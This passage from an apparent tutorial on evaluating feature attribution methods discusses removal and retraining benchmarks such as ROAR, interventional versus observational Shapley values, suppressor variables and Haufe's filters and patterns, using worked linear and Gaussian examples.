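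The defence is stronger for tables than for photographs. A column such as income has a meaning of its own, but users asking about a photograph of a bird want to know about parts such as the beak, not individual pixels. This is a reason to test photographs by removing regions, which also makes the result depend less on how the test describes the pixels within each region.

### What a ranking leaves out

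An attribution vector gives each pixel an amount of credit as well as a rank. In the earlier example of f = x₁ + x₂ at the point (3, 1), the Integrated Gradients scores of (3, 1) attribute three quarters of the output to pixel 1. The vector (3.9, 0.1) has the same total and ranking, so it gets the same score on a removal benchmark, but it gives pixel 1 nearly all the credit.

The three requirements behind those scores, including completeness, determine the scores for any linear model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that for smooth nonlinear models they determine the scores up to a remainder, which is small if the model is nearly linear. The values given by methods that meet these requirements can therefore be wrong even when the ranking is right.

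A ranking also cannot express a relationship between features. Suppose a bank's model predicts default from debt minus income, both on the same scale. The two features matter equally, so they tie in the ranking. The gradient (1, −1) also shows that raising both by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged, which an applicant would want to know.

### What the model uses and what the data contain

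When pixels are redundant, ROAR can fail to identify a correct attribution, as shown earlier, but a test that keeps the original model can still identify it. For example, a model that uses only pixel 1 of the 64 redundant pixels with a correlation of 0.9 has an accuracy of 84%. A perfect attribution gives all the credit to pixel 1, and a wrong one gives it all to pixel 2. The table shows the accuracy after each test removes the top-ranked pixel from every image.

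| Attribution | Original model | Best retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Names pixel 1, which the model reads | 50% | 85% |
| Names pixel 2, which the model ignores | 84% | 85% |

Without retraining, removing the only pixel the model uses makes it give the same answer for every image, so the correct attribution scores much better. With retraining, the two attributions tie, because a new model can use the other 63 pixels. Keeping the original model therefore tests how much its predictions depend on a pixel, while retraining tests how much class information remains after the pixel is removed.

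*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* describes this as a gap between the model's knowledge and the information in the data. It argues that ROAR in effect tests whether an attribution finds every feature relevant to the task, whereas keeping the top-ranked pixels tests whether it finds features that influence the model. But in this example, a new model trained on pixel 2 alone also reaches 84%, so keeping pixels and retraining from scratch cannot distinguish the two attributions either. The version that adjusts only the final layer can distinguish them, because the frozen layers don't pass on any information from pixel 2.

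Researchers who use Shapley values are divided over the same distinction. These values depend on the output we expect from the model when we know only some of the features. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational version uses values that usually occur with the known ones.

Suppose a model outputs x₁ and does not use x₂, and the two features are Gaussian with mean zero, unit variance and correlation 0.9. For the row (1, 1), the interventional values are (1, 0) and the observational values are (0.55, 0.45). The observational values give x₂ nearly half the credit because knowing x₂ tells us a lot about x₁.

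In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found this effect in health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index, which was not an input to the model, got no credit from interventional values but some from observational values. They point out that this could help detect bias, because a model can still depend indirectly on a sensitive column after someone deletes it.

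They argue that the right version depends on the application, and they give an example for each.

- *Loans.* They ranked each applicant's features and set up to ten of them to the average value, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when interventional values determined the order.
- *Genes.* They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

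The loan result was nearly certain in advance. For a linear model, the interventional value is the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Moving the feature to the average changes the model's score by exactly that amount. The gene result depends partly on the model. Chen and colleagues first used a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. When they switched to a model that spreads its weights over the group, interventional values reflected the correlations better too.

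Chen and colleagues still think that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that real data are often highly correlated and people often cannot change one feature at a time. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland also preferred the observational version for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur. The complaint against removing pixels without retraining is much the same.

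### A feature the model needs but the class does not affect

In the earlier example with correlated noise, the best classifier used a feature that does not differ between the classes. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors on a patient's head. One records the brain signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance.

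In symbols, let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let η be Gaussian noise with unit variance. The sensors record

x₁ = y + η and x₂ = η.

The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves exactly y, so the model is always right. Its gradient is (1, −1), so both sensors get equally large weights. But the class means, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), differ only along (1, 0), and x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance.

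The table shows how the best achievable accuracy changes when a test removes one sensor or shifts the two classes towards each other. For each shift, it gives the lowest accuracy across all shift lengths, without GOAR's repair step.

| Change to the data | Best accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove x₁ | 50% |
| Remove x₂ | 84% |
| Shift along the gradient, (1, −1) | 69% |
| Shift along the class difference, (1, 0) | 50% |

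If we subtract s(1, −1) from the images with y = 1 and add it to the others, the difference x₁ − x₂ becomes y(1 − 2s), which still determines the label unless s = ½. At s = ½, both sensors record y/2 + η. The class means are then 1 apart and the noise has unit variance, so the best accuracy is Φ(½), which gives the 69%. A shift of 1 along (1, 0) instead leaves both sensors recording only η, so the classes become identical.

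As in the earlier example, a test that shifts the data and retrains therefore gives the class difference a better score than the gradient. Keeping the original model reverses the order, since a shift of 0.71 along the gradient brings the model's output to zero, while a shift along (1, 0) has to be 1 unit long. Both results are correct, because the model's output changes fastest along the gradient and the classes differ along (1, 0).

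Retraining does not change the result of removal here. With x₂ set to zero, the original model computes x₁, which is also the best rule for a new model whose only input is x₁.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the model's weight vector a filter, because it extracts the signal from the data. They call the direction in which the signal appears a pattern. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight can do both, so its size doesn't show how strongly the signal is present in the corresponding sensor. The filter and the pattern are proportional if the inputs are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

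For a linear model with one output f(x), the pattern has one entry per input,

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f(x)) / Var(f(x)),

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. In the two-sensor example, f(x) equals y, which has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), the class difference. LEACE's edit combines the same two vectors.

Whether to use the pattern or the filter depends on the purpose. A surgeon trying to locate a brain function needs the pattern, because a large filter weight may belong to a sensor that only helps to cancel noise. The filter is the right choice for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because the device has to decode the patient's intention as accurately as possible.

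*Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, for example, converts its filters for imagined hand movements into patterns before checking whether the signals come from the part of the brain that controls movement.

A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are 3 apart in x₁ and equal in x₂, but the noise is correlated so that the best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. According to the Gaussian accuracy formula, the best accuracy is 99% with both inputs, 93% without x₂ and 50% without x₁. The gradient ranks x₂ first and the pattern ranks x₁ first, so removing the top-ranked input leaves 93% for the gradient and 50% for the pattern. The pattern therefore scores better on the removal test, although it doesn't describe the model's weights. This is partly due to units, because x₂ varies much less than x₁. Dividing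 each input by its standard deviation would put x₁ first in the gradient's ranking too.

### Is it a mistake to credit a suppressor?

Later work used this distinction to criticize attribution methods and the tests for them. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives formulas for a general version of the two-sensor problem. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score when the noise is correlated, but the pattern gives it zero. Pixel flipping also credits the suppressor. In the two-sensor example, it gives x₂ half as much credit as x₁, because setting x₂ to zero raises the model's mean squared error by 1 and setting x₁ to zero raises it by 2. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found in experiments that many popular methods do poorly on such data.

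In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues propose that attribution methods should have the statistical association property, which means that they give a feature a nonzero score only if it is statistically related to the label. They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may use age to adjust the reading, and a doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that age affects the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on sex to remove its influence from another column. They criticise ROAR and ROAD because accuracy can fall when a suppressor such as age is removed, which makes a method that credits the suppressor look faithful.

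Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Unplugging the second sensor lowers accuracy by 16 points, so the credit is correct if the question is which sensors to keep. The suppressor can also be decisive in a single case. Suppose y = 1 and η = −1, so the sensors record 0 and −1. The first sensor's reading of 0 favours neither class, and only the second sensor's reading shows that noise has cancelled a positive signal. The interventional Shapley values are (0, 1), which gives x₂ all the credit.

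But it is also misleading to say that the model depends on the noise, because when the heartbeat grows stronger, both readings change together and the output stays the same. The output changes only if the second reading is altered without the first, as in a removal test. Haufe and colleagues use this case to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

The association property fails as a general requirement when features matter only in combination. In the earlier example, where two pixels match in one class and differ in the other, neither pixel is related to the label on its own, so a method with this property would have to give both a score of zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* calls its definition of importance tentative and says that nonlinear cases need further work. It also acknowledges that real suppressors may contain a little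 class information, in which case the correct score is unclear.

It is also unclear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) took resting brain recordings from one epilepsy patient and added an artificial signal to between 2 and all 38 of the usable channels. They trained two kinds of linear classifier to detect it. Channels without the signal got misleadingly high weights only when the signal was weak, and even then they seldom ranked among the top ten.

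This result is reassuring but narrow. In the Gaussian model, a stronger signal multiplies all the best weights by the same factor, so it would not reduce the suppressor's share. The improvement probably comes from how the classifiers learn, since a classifier that already separates all the training examples gains little by cancelling noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also say it is hard to know how strong and widespread the signal is in a real problem.

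### Matching the test to the question

Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve a developer who wants to prune unused features, a physician who suspects a misleading correlation, and a regulator checking for discrimination. No single test can serve all three either. The table matches common questions with tests that can be used to answer them.

| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
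|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does this model react to? | Change the inputs and keep the model, as in pixel flipping or ROAD | The changed inputs may be unrealistic |
| Which columns could we stop collecting? | Delete the same columns from every row and retrain | Redundant columns have to be tested together as well as singly |
| Which inputs are related to the class? | Compare each input with the label, or compute the pattern | Misses inputs that matter only in combination |
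| Along which direction do the classes differ? | Shift the data and retrain, as in GOAR | Depends on units and on the repair step |
| Are the sizes of the scores right? | Use a model whose contributions are known | Such models are usually simple |

Redundancy does not distort the result for someone deciding which columns to collect. If accuracy stays at 85% without pixel 1, they don't need to collect pixel 1, even if the current model uses it.

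ROAR comes closest to this test, but it removes different pixels from each image, and someone deciding what to collect would not do that. Researchers mostly use ROAR to compare attribution methods. In such comparisons, a good score is evidence that a method finds class information that the other pixels do not duplicate, but weaker evidence that the method describes the model, as the tie in the 64-pixel example shows.
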